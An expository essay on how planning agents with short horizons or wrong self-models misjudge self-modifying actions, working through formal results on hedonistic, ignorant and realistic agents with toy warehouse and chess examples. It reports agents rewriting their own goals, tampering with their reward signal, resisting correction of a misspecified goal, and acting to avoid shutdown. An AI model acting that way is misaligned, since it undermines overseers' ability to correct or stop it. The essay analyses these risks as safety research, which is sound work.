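# What a short planning horizon hides about an agent's own later preferences

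## How a planner looks ahead and what it can leave out

A planning agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions by predicting what they will lead to. Chess programs and many robot controllers work this way. Prediction takes computing time and becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes, so most planning agents predict only a limited number of future steps. That number is called the planning horizon, or H. The agent has either a rough estimate of what happens beyond the horizon or no estimate at all.

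Some actions change the agent as well as its surroundings, as when a robot installs new software on itself or a person takes the first of many drinks. The change is a preference shift if the agent then pursues a different goal, and a policy change if it keeps its goal but acts differently. An action is self-corrupting if it makes the agent's later behaviour worse by the standard the agent holds when it acts. A short plan can include such an action but leave out its later effects. Researchers have found this problem in formal theory, small simulated worlds, robot control and language models, and the cause of the omission is not always the same.

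### The parts of a planner

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to collect numerical rewards. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Part of a robot's policy might be "return to the charger when the battery falls below a fifth". Later rewards usually count for less, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's worth by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the survey calls such an agent myopic. Another interpretation of 1 − γ is the chance that everything ends at the next step. Under this interpretation, a robot that decides ten times a second with γ = 0.95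 acts as if it expected to have about two seconds left.

A value function estimates the total discounted reward an agent can expect from a situation if it follows a given policy from then on. The same situation can therefore have different values under different policies. For example, a robot at the top of a staircase is in a good position if its policy is to take the lift, but in a terrible one if its policy is to drive straight ahead.

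Learning such estimates from complete outcomes is slow, so agents often use bootstrapping, learning one estimate partly from another. If a robot earns 1 point going from the office to the corridor and already rates the corridor at 10, it can rate the office at 11 (ignoring discounting) without waiting for the day to end. Any error in the corridor's rating passes into the office's.

A world model learns to predict what follows from an action. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), a recent family of robot models, the world model predicts how a robot's movement will change a numerical summary of the camera image. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the prediction over several steps. To plan, the robot searches for the H actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal, and it repeats the search at every time step.

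Engineers call that repetition a receding horizon. The agent plans H steps, carries out the first action, observes the new situation, and plans H steps again. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses this loop. Replanning corrects many mistakes. If a cup has slipped, the next plan starts from the cup's new position.

A bare H-step plan still ignores everything after step H. The usual remedy is a terminal value, a value estimate added at the end of the plan to stand for all the rest. With rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and V for the value of the situation in which the plan ends, the score of a plan becomes

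r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹·r(H) + γᴴ·V

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built a controller on this pattern and ran it on 104 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a dog-shaped robot run. It looks three steps ahead, in episodes that last between 100 and 500 decisions. At each decision it runs six or more rounds of search, scoring 512 candidate action sequences in each round and shifting towards the better ones, and then executes only the first action of the result. They note that without a terminal value, such a planner finds plans that are good only in the short term. If the reward is the same at every step and γ = 0.99, their setting for the 500-decision tasks, the three planned steps supply about 3 percent of the score and the terminal value supplies the other 97 percent. Like any value, V holds only for the policy it assumes.

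### Inside or outside the world

The standard picture of an agent and its environment leaves out actions that change the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei, a dualistic agent, plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. Nothing in the game can reach him, so he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy, an embedded agent, is part of the world she acts on. She is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so her actions can improve her, damage her or change what she wants.

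Much of the theory is about agents like Alexei. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learning agent, as a dualist of this sort. AIXI adapts its actions to what it observes, but it calculates as if nothing in the environment will ever overwrite the rule it uses to adapt.

Any physical machine is in Emmy's position. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The accident counts as much as the deliberate edit because both change the machine's future policy. Their mathematical model splits each action into one part that acts on the world and another that selects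 the agent's policy or goal for the next step. The model makes the generous assumption, which the paper says future work should relax, that agents know which choice leads to which later self. The rover presumably didn't know that its choice of route would make it drive worse afterward.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an embedded agent could instead predict its own actions along with everything else. However, modeling itself creates other difficulties for the agent.

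### One action, six scores

For example, a warehouse robot might earn points for sorting parcels. It can install a patch that unlocks an extra bay and immediately brings in 5 points. The patch also replaces the robot's goal with keeping its battery full. The battery starts full, so nothing looks different at first. From step 4 through the end of the shift at step 20, trips to the charger make the robot lose 2 points of sorting per step, or 34 points over 17 steps. Judged by the robot's original goal, installing the patch is worth 5 − 34 = −29 points.

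The table shows the scores different planners would assign to the patch. Each figure is the undiscounted difference from leaving the patch alone.

| Planner | What enters the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, nothing beyond | the gain | +5 |
| 5 steps, nothing beyond | the gain and 2 steps of loss | +1 |
| 6 steps, nothing beyond | the gain and 3 steps of loss | −1 |
| 20 steps | the gain and all 17 steps of loss | −29 |
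| 3 steps, plus a terminal value for the unaltered robot | the gain | +5 |
| 20 steps, with the present policy held fixed | the gain | +5 |

The bare 3-step plan contains nothing false, but it goes wrong because the harm falls after its cutoff. With three more steps, the score drops below zero and the robot leaves the patch alone. In 1973 Hans Berliner named this pattern the horizon effect in chess programs, which blunder when the refutation lies just deeper than their search. Replanning doesn't help the robot, because a 3-step plan first includes the loss at step 4 when it is made at step 2. By then the altered robot is doing the planning, and under its new goal a trip to the charger is not a loss.

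Adding a terminal value brings steps 4 to 20 into the score, but the value is estimated from experience with a robot that sorts parcels, not with the altered robot. Three steps after the patch, the parcels, the battery and the robot's position all look normal, so the estimate is the same as it would have been without the patch, and the total stays at +5. This is a policy mismatch, which means that the value estimate assumes one policy while the robot follows another. The mismatch causes the error, not the short horizon, because a terminal value for the altered robot would add −34 at the end of the same three steps and give the correct total of −29.

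The 20-step planner in the bottom row has a different defect. Its model has no variable for the robot's disposition, meaning how the robot would actually act later. In all 20 steps it simulates, the robot sorts parcels as it does today. Everitt and colleagues call agents that predict this way ignorant and contrast them with realistic agents, which account for changes in their own later behavior. They add that agents with a dualistic design are typically ignorant.

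Ordinary receding-horizon control has this defect. The planner searches over sequences of H actions, and when it scores the fifth action, it assumes the robot will take that action at step 5. (A planner that trusts its later selves to follow today's plan is called naive, and one that predicts what they will really do is called sophisticated.) So the search in *V-JEPA 2* or TD-MPC2 is not enough to produce even the +1 and the −1 in the table, because they require a prediction of what the altered robot would choose, regardless of what the plan specifies.

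Some recent hardware evidence indirectly suggests that a missing self-model matters. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) compared planners on a peg-insertion task after the largest movement the robot arm could make had been halved. One planner had a self-model, a part of its predictions that concerns its own behaviour, and had learned from practice which intermediate goals the weakened arm could still reach. It completed 11 insertions. Another planner had the same number of practice episodes, but its world model stayed the same after the change, and it completed 3. The result supports the general point that a planner goes wrong when the agent changes and the model does not, although the two planners differed in other ways too. It is not evidence about self-corrupting choices, because the experimenters weakened the arm and the change affected an ability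 rather than a preference.

A longer horizon, then, fixes only the cutoff, with one qualification. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey from the standpoint of control engineering, notes that the accuracy of the terminal value matters less as the horizon grows. In the warehouse example, if a planner correctly predicted six steps of the altered robot and then added a terminal value for the unaltered one, it would get −1, which is enough to reject the patch. The terminal value is as wrong as before, but it now covers 14 steps of loss instead of 17. A longer horizon doesn't help even this much when the model leaves out the disposition, because the total is +5 over twenty steps and would still be +5 over two thousand.

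Heavy discounting can lead to the same choice for quite another reason. At γ = 0.5, a planner that predicts all 20 steps and the altered robot correctly still scores the patch at about +4.5, because a loss at step 4 weighs an eighth of a loss now and each later one weighs less. That planner has left nothing out. It gives little weight to what comes late, and by its own standard the patch is a good bargain. (The bargain stops being good at a γ of about 0.8.)

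### Looking safer and being safer

An action "looks safer" to a planner when the planner scores it higher than a fully informed planner would, and "looks riskier" when the planner scores it lower. The fully informed planner has the same present goal and discount factor, but it predicts the whole future, including the change in the agent itself. It scores the patch at −29, so the patch looks safer to every planner in the table except the one that also reaches −29. This includes the 6-step planner, which rejects the patch even though its score of −1 is 28 points too high.

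A short horizon can also make a self-corrupting action look riskier than it is. Suppose a patch makes the robot sort badly for steps 1 to 3, losing 2 points at each step, then wears off and unlocks a bay worth 10 points at step 10. A bare 3-step plan scores the patch at −6, but its total over all 10 steps is +4.

Both verdicts depend on judging the future by the goal the agent has when it acts. Everitt and colleagues measure performance the same way, using the agent's original goal and what its later selves would actually do. They call an agent hedonistic if it judges each moment by the goal it has at that moment. Such an agent could rate the battery patch a great success.

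The score doesn't show whether an action is safe for other people, because it reflects only the robot's goal, which may be a bad one. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that foresees changes to itself and judges them by its present goal will resist its designers' attempts to repair a wrongly specified goal. Suppose the battery patch were such a repair, a crude way to stop a robot that sorts parcels onto the wrong trucks. The fully informed planner would refuse the patch because its score is −29, while the 3-step planner would install it to gain 5 points.

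## An agent that can rewrite its own goal

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger of self-modification with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types a move, such as "Knight F3", and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent's goal is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, in this case the latest reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good chess moves, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Every outcome, including a lost game, then has the highest possible utility.

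A well-known informal argument implies that a capable agent would not use the command. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system will protect its utility function, because a later self with a different goal will do less for the present goal. He imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. A change of goal affects everything the agent does from then on, so he expected such systems to think carefully before changing themselves. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists even the mild change of having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess.

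Whether this argument applies to the agent with the buggy interface depends on how that agent calculates the value of its future. Everitt and colleagues define three ways of calculating it, and the argument holds for only one of them.

### Actions that choose the next goal

At each step in the model, the chess agent chooses both a move and its utility function for the next step. It keeps its goal by choosing its current utility function again. In a parallel version, the agent instead chooses its next policy by naming it, for instance with the text of a program.

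The two versions have much the same consequences. An agent that picks a new goal also picks the policy that serves that goal best. Conversely, any policy is the best one under a utility function that assigns 1 to following it and 0 to departing from it. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in either version, because a program that plays better with practice is still following one fixed rule for turning its whole past experience into a move.

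The agent in this model has deliberately exaggerated powers. It can make any modification at any time without using any resources. If such an agent reliably leaves its goal alone, a less capable agent built on the same principles has even less opportunity to go wrong.

The agent also adds up discounted utility over an infinite future, with no planning horizon. Each step contributes between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

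### Three value functions

In the formulas below, h is everything that has happened so far, and h′ is h extended by one action and the environment's response. E is the average over the responses the agent expects, and V is the value of continuing from h′ under a given policy. The three kinds of agent score an action a as follows.

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_next(h′) + γ·V(h′, π_now) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ·V(h′, π_now) ]

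Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ·V(h′, π_next) ]

u_now is the utility function the agent has while planning, and it stays fixed throughout the calculation. The action installs u_next, so u_next can change at every step. Similarly, π_now is the policy the agent is evaluating, and π_next is the policy the action installs.

The hedonistic agent judges each step by the goal it will have after that step, while the other two judge by their present goals. Only the realistic agent predicts the moves its altered self would make.

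Some invented numbers show what the difference does to the chess agent. Suppose it earns 0.4 per move on average while it is trying to win. Once its utility is always 1, it has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it plays carelessly and earns 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the scores are these:

| Agent | Keeping the goal | Rewriting the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 40 | 100 | Rewrites it |
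| Ignorant | 40 | 40 | Either |
| Realistic | 40 | 10.3 | Keeps it |

The figure of 10.3 is the sum of 0.4 for the move the agent makes along with the rewrite and 9.9 for all the careless moves afterward. Rewriting is worth this much by the original goal, whichever agent does it, so the hedonistic agent overrates the command by 89.7 points and the ignorant agent by 29.7.

### The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal

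Theorem 14 shows that always choosing the constant utility function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever has happened so far and whatever it does in the world. No step can be worth more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). An agent that sets its utility to 1 at every step reaches that maximum.

Better foresight wouldn't help. The hedonistic formula above mispredicts the altered agent's moves because it contains π_now, but Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if π_next replaces π_now. The agent would then foresee every careless move and lost game, and would still assign each the maximum utility.

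The agent's behavior after the rewrite is less certain. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving so that it can keep receiving maximum utility, which could make it hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues compare such an agent to a computer virus, which is very simple but survives well. In a milder case, the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

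### The ignorant agent is indifferent

Theorem 15 compares two policies that make the same chess moves and differ only in one self-modification. An ignorant agent gives both the same value. The environment's response depends on the chess move and not on the modification, and the utility function depends only on moves and responses. The agent also simulates its next move with its present policy, which doesn't change in the simulation. The two sums are therefore equal term by term.

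An optimal ignorant agent may therefore type the command or not, and its calculation does not determine which. The main risk is that the agent might damage itself without having any reason to, either by installing a policy that plays terribly or by wrecking its own circuitry.

The proof also shows why looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem. The two sums match term by term, so they are equal after 3 terms, after 3,000 terms, and in the infinite total that the model uses.

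The agent is indifferent because modifying itself is assumed to have no other effect on its reward. In practice a modification usually has some other effect, and that effect would decide whether the agent makes it. For example, the planner that held the robot's policy fixed preferred the warehouse patch because it came with 5 points of extra sorting. In the chess interface, if the command takes up a turn and doesn't count as a legal move, the ignorant agent loses a little reward by typing it and will play chess instead. It then keeps its goal, but only because the command wastes a turn. A bug that gave a tiny bonus for the command would reverse the choice.

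### The realistic agent makes only harmless changes

According to Theorem 16, if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every later policy it installs will also choose optimal actions, judged by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches.

The proof covers one handover at a time. Suppose the policy now in charge is optimal and is considering a successor that plays well except against one rare opening, where it blunders. In the model, the agent must give every possible observation some probability, however small, so the blunder lowers the successor's average score. The agent could make the same chess move now and hand over to its original policy, which doesn't blunder. That option has a strictly higher average score, so an optimal policy won't choose the flawed successor. The next policy in charge is therefore optimal too, and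 the same reasoning applies to the one after it.

The agent may still change itself. It could swap in a faster program that plays equally good moves, or adopt a policy that would play badly in positions it will never reach. Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage that their agent needs no built-in penalty for self-modification, because such a penalty would block useful changes along with harmful ones.

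Within the model, though, the agent can't gain anything by modifying itself. For any policy that rewrites itself, Everitt and colleagues construct a fixed policy that takes the same actions in the same circumstances and has the same value. This is because the model ignores the time and resources that computation takes. A real machine might gain a great deal by making itself faster, and Omohundro expected powerful systems to seek such improvements persistently, even by getting around barriers their designers had put up.

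As Everitt and colleagues say, the agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, because the realistic value function is the same as their measure of performance. The theorem's real contribution is to rule out a series of handovers in which each change appears acceptable but the final policy is bad.

The theorem protects the chess agent's goal of receiving reward, but not the reward signal itself. A realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports a reward of 1 after every move. Researchers call such tampering wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centers of their own brains. Omohundro's example was a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal counter of won games. The robot can increase the counter without playing. His remedy was to define the goal by what happens in the world.

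### Hibbard's earlier proof

Four years before this work, Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) formalized part of Omohundro's argument. Hibbard wanted to design agents that wouldn't feed themselves false observations, so he proposed defining an agent's utility by its learned model of the environment instead of its raw observations. Such an agent has a reason to keep watching the world accurately, because blocking its own view would make its estimates worse. But this would help little if the agent could rewrite its utility function and then start deluding itself.

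His Proposition 4 addresses this worry for an agent that chooses an action and its next policy together and values the pair by what the next policy would really do. In the later terminology, this is a realistic agent. Under the proposition, the agent always has an action that keeps its present policy and is at least as good as any alternative, and it will choose such an action. The proof is by contradiction. If switching were strictly better, the new policy would have to make a better choice than the old one after some later observation. But the old policy, by definition, already makes the best choice available after every observation.

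Hibbard's argument differs from Theorem 16 in how the agent handles ties. Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, because a change with no benefit isn't worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and let the agent break ties in any way. They therefore show that every optimal policy is safe, whereas Hibbard's proof shows only that a safe one exists. They also point out that his conclusion holds for ignorant agents too, since an agent that is indifferent to every modification will never change if it requires an improvement to do so.

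That tie-breaking rule would protect the ignorant chess agent when the command carries no penalty, but not the warehouse robot, whose planner scores the patch as 5 points better than no patch. A preference for leaving things alone protects an ignorant agent only until a harmful change brings some visible benefit, and harmful changes often do.

Hibbard also assumes a constant discount factor. An agent whose weighting of the future changed as time passed could disagree with its later selves even if they all had the same utility function.

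### What the guarantee depends on

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what each modification does. The chess agent knows that the command will set its utility to 1 and can work out how it would play afterward. If it thought the command only changed the color of the board, it would predict its usual play and give the command a score of 40, just as the ignorant agent does. The agent therefore needs a correct self-model as well as the realistic formula. The theorem also requires exact optimization, and its guarantee can fail for agents that are only nearly optimal.

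Another assumption is that neither the agent's beliefs about the environment nor its utility function depends on its self-modifications. This sounds like a technicality, but it excludes most of the cases in which Omohundro himself expected a rational agent to change its goal. Omohundro described a utility function that rewards the agent for storing a different utility function, which he thought no one was likely to build. The theorem excludes it because such a function depends on the modification directly. He also described an agent that changes its goal so that it values revenge, and then shows the new goal to its rivals to deter them. This works only if the rivals respond to the change, and in the model nothing in the environment ever does. (His remaining exception was an agent that deletes part of a bulky utility function to save storage. Storage is free in the model.)

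The theorem also doesn't cover more ordinary bargains, for the same reason. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes a very poor system that accepts payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system that accepts a partial change to its goals to avoid destruction. Similarly, suppose the chess agent's operators will shut it down after the current move unless it types the command. Keeping its goal is then worth 0.4 and rewriting it is worth 10.3, both measured by its present goal. A realistic agent would type the command, and by that measure it would be right to do so. A realistic agent protects its goal only when keeping the goal is the best way to achieve it.

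### The price of realism

A realistic agent protects its present goal, so it also resists correction when that goal is badly specified. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as the main risk of the realistic design. Alignment researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts such correction.

The same reasoning can lead an agent to remove parts of its own design. Some proposals have an agent start with a rough utility function and improve it as it learns what people want. If the agent judges the future by its present, rough version, every planned improvement looks like a loss, and it has an incentive to remove the part of itself that learns. Designers also often make an agent try a random action now and then so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Most of these experiments look like a waste under the agent's current estimates, so a realistic agent may rewrite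 itself into one that never explores.

The ignorant agent has neither incentive, because it doesn't distinguish a self that learns from one that doesn't. That makes it easier both to correct and to damage. Some researchers have proposed building agents to ignore their own changes so that they are easier to correct. Such an agent could in principle model self-modification accurately and still score its actions with the ignorant formula.

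### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Everitt and colleagues' proof applies to agents that use a particular formula, whereas Omohundro expected almost any sufficiently powerful system to preserve its goals. That idea has become part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation.

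Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that goal preservation is not a convergent instrumental goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to cover agents with any goal, however strange. They argue that means-rationality never forbids an agent to give up a goal.

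A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. She never fails to take a means required by a goal she has at the time. The conclusion is only that an agent that gives up its goal isn't making a mistake about means. This doesn't imply that AI systems will abandon their goals, and it is compatible with the claim that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

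The way philosophers describe instrumental rationality gives the argument some support. On the "wide-scope" interpretation, the requirement forbids an agent to intend an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and not intend that means, all at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out: intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Dropping the end satisfies the requirement as fully as the other two. The encyclopedia also reports an objection to treating the three as equals.

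Critics have replied that Marian does make a mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps the goal, yet she gives the goal up. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of a means one will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the resulting failure comes only after the goal is gone. The critics answer that an agent is irrational as soon as she fails to take a necessary means to an end she still has, and that keeping the goal is such a means.

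This answer seems right for a planner of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe. The realistic agent scores outcomes when it chooses, using the goal it has then, so it counts the 29.7 points it would lose by typing the command even though its later self won't miss them. To leave the loss out, the agent would have to stop counting failures once it no longer had the goal, which is close to the hedonistic standard. Southan and colleagues conclude only that an agent may abandon its goal. This is weaker than Theorem 14, in which the hedonistic agent has an incentive to do so.

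Their argument does show that Omohundro's conclusion needs a premise about what having a goal involves. If having a goal means ranking whole futures by it, including futures in which one no longer cares about it, then goal preservation follows in ordinary cases. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes this premise explicit when it describes an agent "purely fixated" on maximizing its utility function and intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function. Preservation doesn't follow if having a goal only requires pursuing it for as long as one has it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to reach an intermediate conclusion. He finds that rational choice is biased toward preserving desires even when the desires are picked at random, but this is a tendency across many possible agents, not a requirement on each.

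### Whether two steps are enough

Another reply is that the timing problem describes an extremely short-sighted agent. An agent that counts only the current step has no reason to keep its goal, because a new goal takes effect at the next step. An agent that plans just two steps ahead would foresee its altered self making a bad second move, so it would keep its goal.

Planning a second step ahead gives an agent a reason to keep its goal only if the agent correctly predicts how its altered self will behave and judges the result by its present goal. The three value functions show this for a chess agent that plans two moves ahead, using the earlier numbers. A realistic agent scores keeping the goal at about 0.80 and rewriting it at about 0.50, so it keeps the goal. An ignorant agent scores both at 0.80, and a hedonistic agent scores rewriting at 1.99.

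Even then, two steps may be too few, because a new goal can lead to the same actions as the old one for some time before the actions differ. Suppose the chess agent could adopt the goal of playing to win for 30 moves and then losing on purpose. A realistic agent that looks two moves ahead sees no difference and may accept the new goal. Its self-model is accurate, and it goes wrong only because the harm comes later than the two moves it considers.

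A longer horizon helps an agent of this kind. Everitt and colleagues note that if two futures agree for a certain number of steps, their total utilities can differ only by what the remaining steps could contribute. A realistic planner that predicts H steps correctly and ignores the rest can therefore misjudge the difference between two options by at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that limit is 98 points out of a possible 100 for two steps, 37 for a hundred and less than 1 for five hundred. The limit does not apply to the ignorant agent, which still overrates the original command by 29.7 points with an infinite horizon.

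## Nearly rational agents that self-modify

Theorem 16 covers agents that always find the best action, which real planners can't do because they have to stop searching at some point. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an almost perfect agent need not be almost safe. An agent that loses at most 0.1 points out of 100, measured from its first step, may replace its policy with later ones that eventually earn nothing.

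They use the model of Everitt and colleagues and its realistic agents, but give each agent a flaw.

### Four imperfect agents

An ε-optimizer has the right goal and the right picture of the world, but its choices may fall short of the best available by up to ε. If ε = 0.1, a chess agent that could earn 40 points may choose moves that earn only 39.9.

The other three agents choose perfectly but are wrong about something:

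- The misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at any step.
- The misinformed agent has wrong beliefs about the environment, and its probability for the next observation can be off by up to ε. Tětek and colleagues call this agent "ignorant", but unlike the ignorant agent of the chess example, it does foresee its own changes.
- The impatient agent has a discount factor below the correct one.

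To measure the harm, Tětek and colleagues pick a later step t and compare what the policy the agent is following by then will earn from that step on with what its original policy would earn. They count this loss at full weight, as would a person alive at step t who shares the agent's original goal.

### How a small tolerance permits a large loss

The main bound, Theorem 7, has a short proof. Suppose the policy in charge at step t will lose δ points compared with the original policy. The agent could have made the same moves up to step t and then kept its original policy. Seen from step 1, the loss is t − 1 steps away, so it costs the agent only γ^(t−1)·δ. An ε-optimizer never gives up more than ε in total, so

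γ^(t−1)·δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

A policy also can't lose more than the most it could earn, so the worst possible loss at step t is the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ). Setting ε to 0 gives Theorem 16 again.

Because γ is less than 1, the bound grows exponentially with t. For ε = 0.1 it takes these values:

| Step | Worst loss at γ = 0.99 (maximum 100) | Worst loss at γ = 0.9 (maximum 10) |
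|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| 44 | 0.15 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 10 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 500 | 15 | 10 |
| 688 | 99.7 | 10 |

The bound reaches its maximum after about 688 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 44 at γ = 0.9. Part of the difference arises because the tolerance of 0.1 is a larger share of the maximum at γ = 0.9, which is 10, than of the maximum at γ = 0.99, which is 100. If the tolerance is a thousandth of the maximum in both cases, the bound at γ = 0.9 reaches its maximum after about 66 steps, still roughly a tenth as many as at γ = 0.99.

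Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to the bound. At every step it chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. It takes the good action and installs a successor that is identical except that its counter is one higher. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the policy whose counter reads 689 switches to the worthless action, and so do all its successors. The loss is just under 0.1 points when discounted to step 1, but when measured from step 689 it is all 100 points the agent could still have earned.

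The original policy in this example is nearly optimal at any date. If it were restored at step 600, it would restart its count and lose only 0.1 points from there. In general, restoring the original policy can lose at most ε and may gain far more. An agent that can't modify itself always keeps its original policy, so its losses don't grow. This holds only if the fixed policy is within ε of optimal in every situation, not just at the start. A fixed policy that computed the date from its history could also stop working after step 688 and still be within 0.1 of optimal at step 1.

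The chess agent with the buggy interface would lose 29.7 points by typing the command that rewrites its goal, so an ε-optimizer with a tolerance of 0.1 doesn't type it. But if the command had a timer that delayed the careless play until after 568 moves, the loss as valued at the first move would be just under 0.1 points, and the agent might accept it. The agent's forecast would be complete and correct, but the loss would be too small for the agent to avoid reliably.

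The bound holds on average over everything the agent might observe, so in an unlucky case the loss can come much sooner. Suppose the agent's first observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rare. The agent could install a successor that acts perfectly after the common observation but is worthless after the rare one. At γ = 0.99 the successor loses 99 points in the rare case, beginning at the second step, but only 0.099 points on average. Tětek and colleagues' version of this example attaches the loss to the common observation, which must be a slip, because the average loss would then exceed the agent's tolerance. A perfect optimizer would reject this successor for the same reason it rejects one that blunders against a rare chess opening.

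### Wrong goals and wrong beliefs

The misaligned and misinformed agents don't deteriorate this way. They choose perfectly according to their slightly wrong knowledge, so they never install a successor that does worse by that knowledge. Their worst possible loss is the same at step 688 as at step 1, and equals that of an agent that can't modify itself.

The misaligned agent's utility for each step is off by at most ε, so its value for any future is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). It may overrate the option it takes and underrate the option it rejects, each by up to that amount. Its loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20 points out of 100 when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

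The corresponding bound for the misinformed agent is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). This bound can be very large because small errors about each step accumulate over a long forecast. At γ = 0.99, an error of ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 99.5 out of 100.

In an example based on Tětek and colleagues' construction, a machine earns 1 point per step until it breaks. Careful handling never breaks it, and rough handling has a 2 percent chance of breaking it at each step. The agent believes that both carry a 1 percent chance, so it may always choose rough handling and earn about 33 points instead of 100. The loss is already severe at the start, which is the only reason it doesn't grow with time.

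### Impatience can be costly from the start

The impatient agent's worst possible loss doesn't grow with time either. Theorem 13 gives the same bound at every step, with or without self-modification. But this loss can also be large immediately.

For example, suppose an agent discounts at γ = 0.9 when the correct factor is 0.99. Option A pays 1 point per step for seven steps and then nothing. Option B pays nothing for seven steps and then 1 point per step forever. At γ = 0.9, A is worth 5.2 and B is worth 4.8, so the agent chooses A. At the correct factor, A is worth 6.8 and B is worth 93.2, so choosing A gives up about 86 points.

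The worst case has the same form: the agent takes a short burst of reward and gives up a long stream that starts later. When γ is close to 1, the loss is at most approximately

(2·γ*ⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ*), with n = −1/lg γ.

Here γ* is the correct discount factor and lg is the logarithm to base 2. The agent's weights halve every n steps, where n is about 6.6 at γ = 0.9. Since 0.99^6.6 is about 0.936, the bound is about 87 out of 100.

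Tětek and colleagues print the exponent as 1/lg γ, without the minus sign. That can't be right, because the loss would then be about 114 when only 100 points are available. Their proof of Theorem 13 uses −1/lg γ, rounded up, and the theorem's exact bound also comes to about 87. A simpler bound in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives 90 for the same two discount factors.

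Impatience can also help, according to that paper, because a planner that has learned its world model from little data makes larger errors the further ahead it looks. For small random environments with a correct factor of 0.99, the paper's bound on the total loss was lowest at a planning factor of 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples, and at the correct factor with more than 900,000.

Impatience does more damage when the agent's choices are also imperfect, because with a lower discount factor γ, the weight given to a loss falls faster the later it comes. Tětek and colleagues conclude in slides from 2021 that exponential discounting is "the culprit". If an agent had a fixed lifetime and didn't discount, a loss would count equally whenever it came, so a tolerance of 0.1 would never permit a loss of more than 0.1.

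### What a hard cutoff implies

Combining a theorem from Tětek and colleagues with a bound from Everitt and colleagues gives a result for a planner that ignores everything after step H. Tětek and colleagues don't analyze this kind of planner, and the derivation below appears in neither paper.

Suppose a planner finds the actions that maximize discounted reward over the first H steps exactly. Suppose also that its first action settles all its later policies, because the successor it installs selects the next successor, and so on. No alternative earns more over the first H steps, so any net loss must come after them. Given the limit that Everitt and colleagues put on what those later steps can contribute, the planner is an ε-optimizer with

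ε ≤ γᴴ/(1 − γ).

Theorem 7 limits the loss at step t to γᴴ/(1 − γ) divided by γ^(t−1). At step H + 1 the two powers of γ cancel, leaving 1/(1 − γ), which is the most the agent could earn, so the theorem guarantees nothing from that step on.

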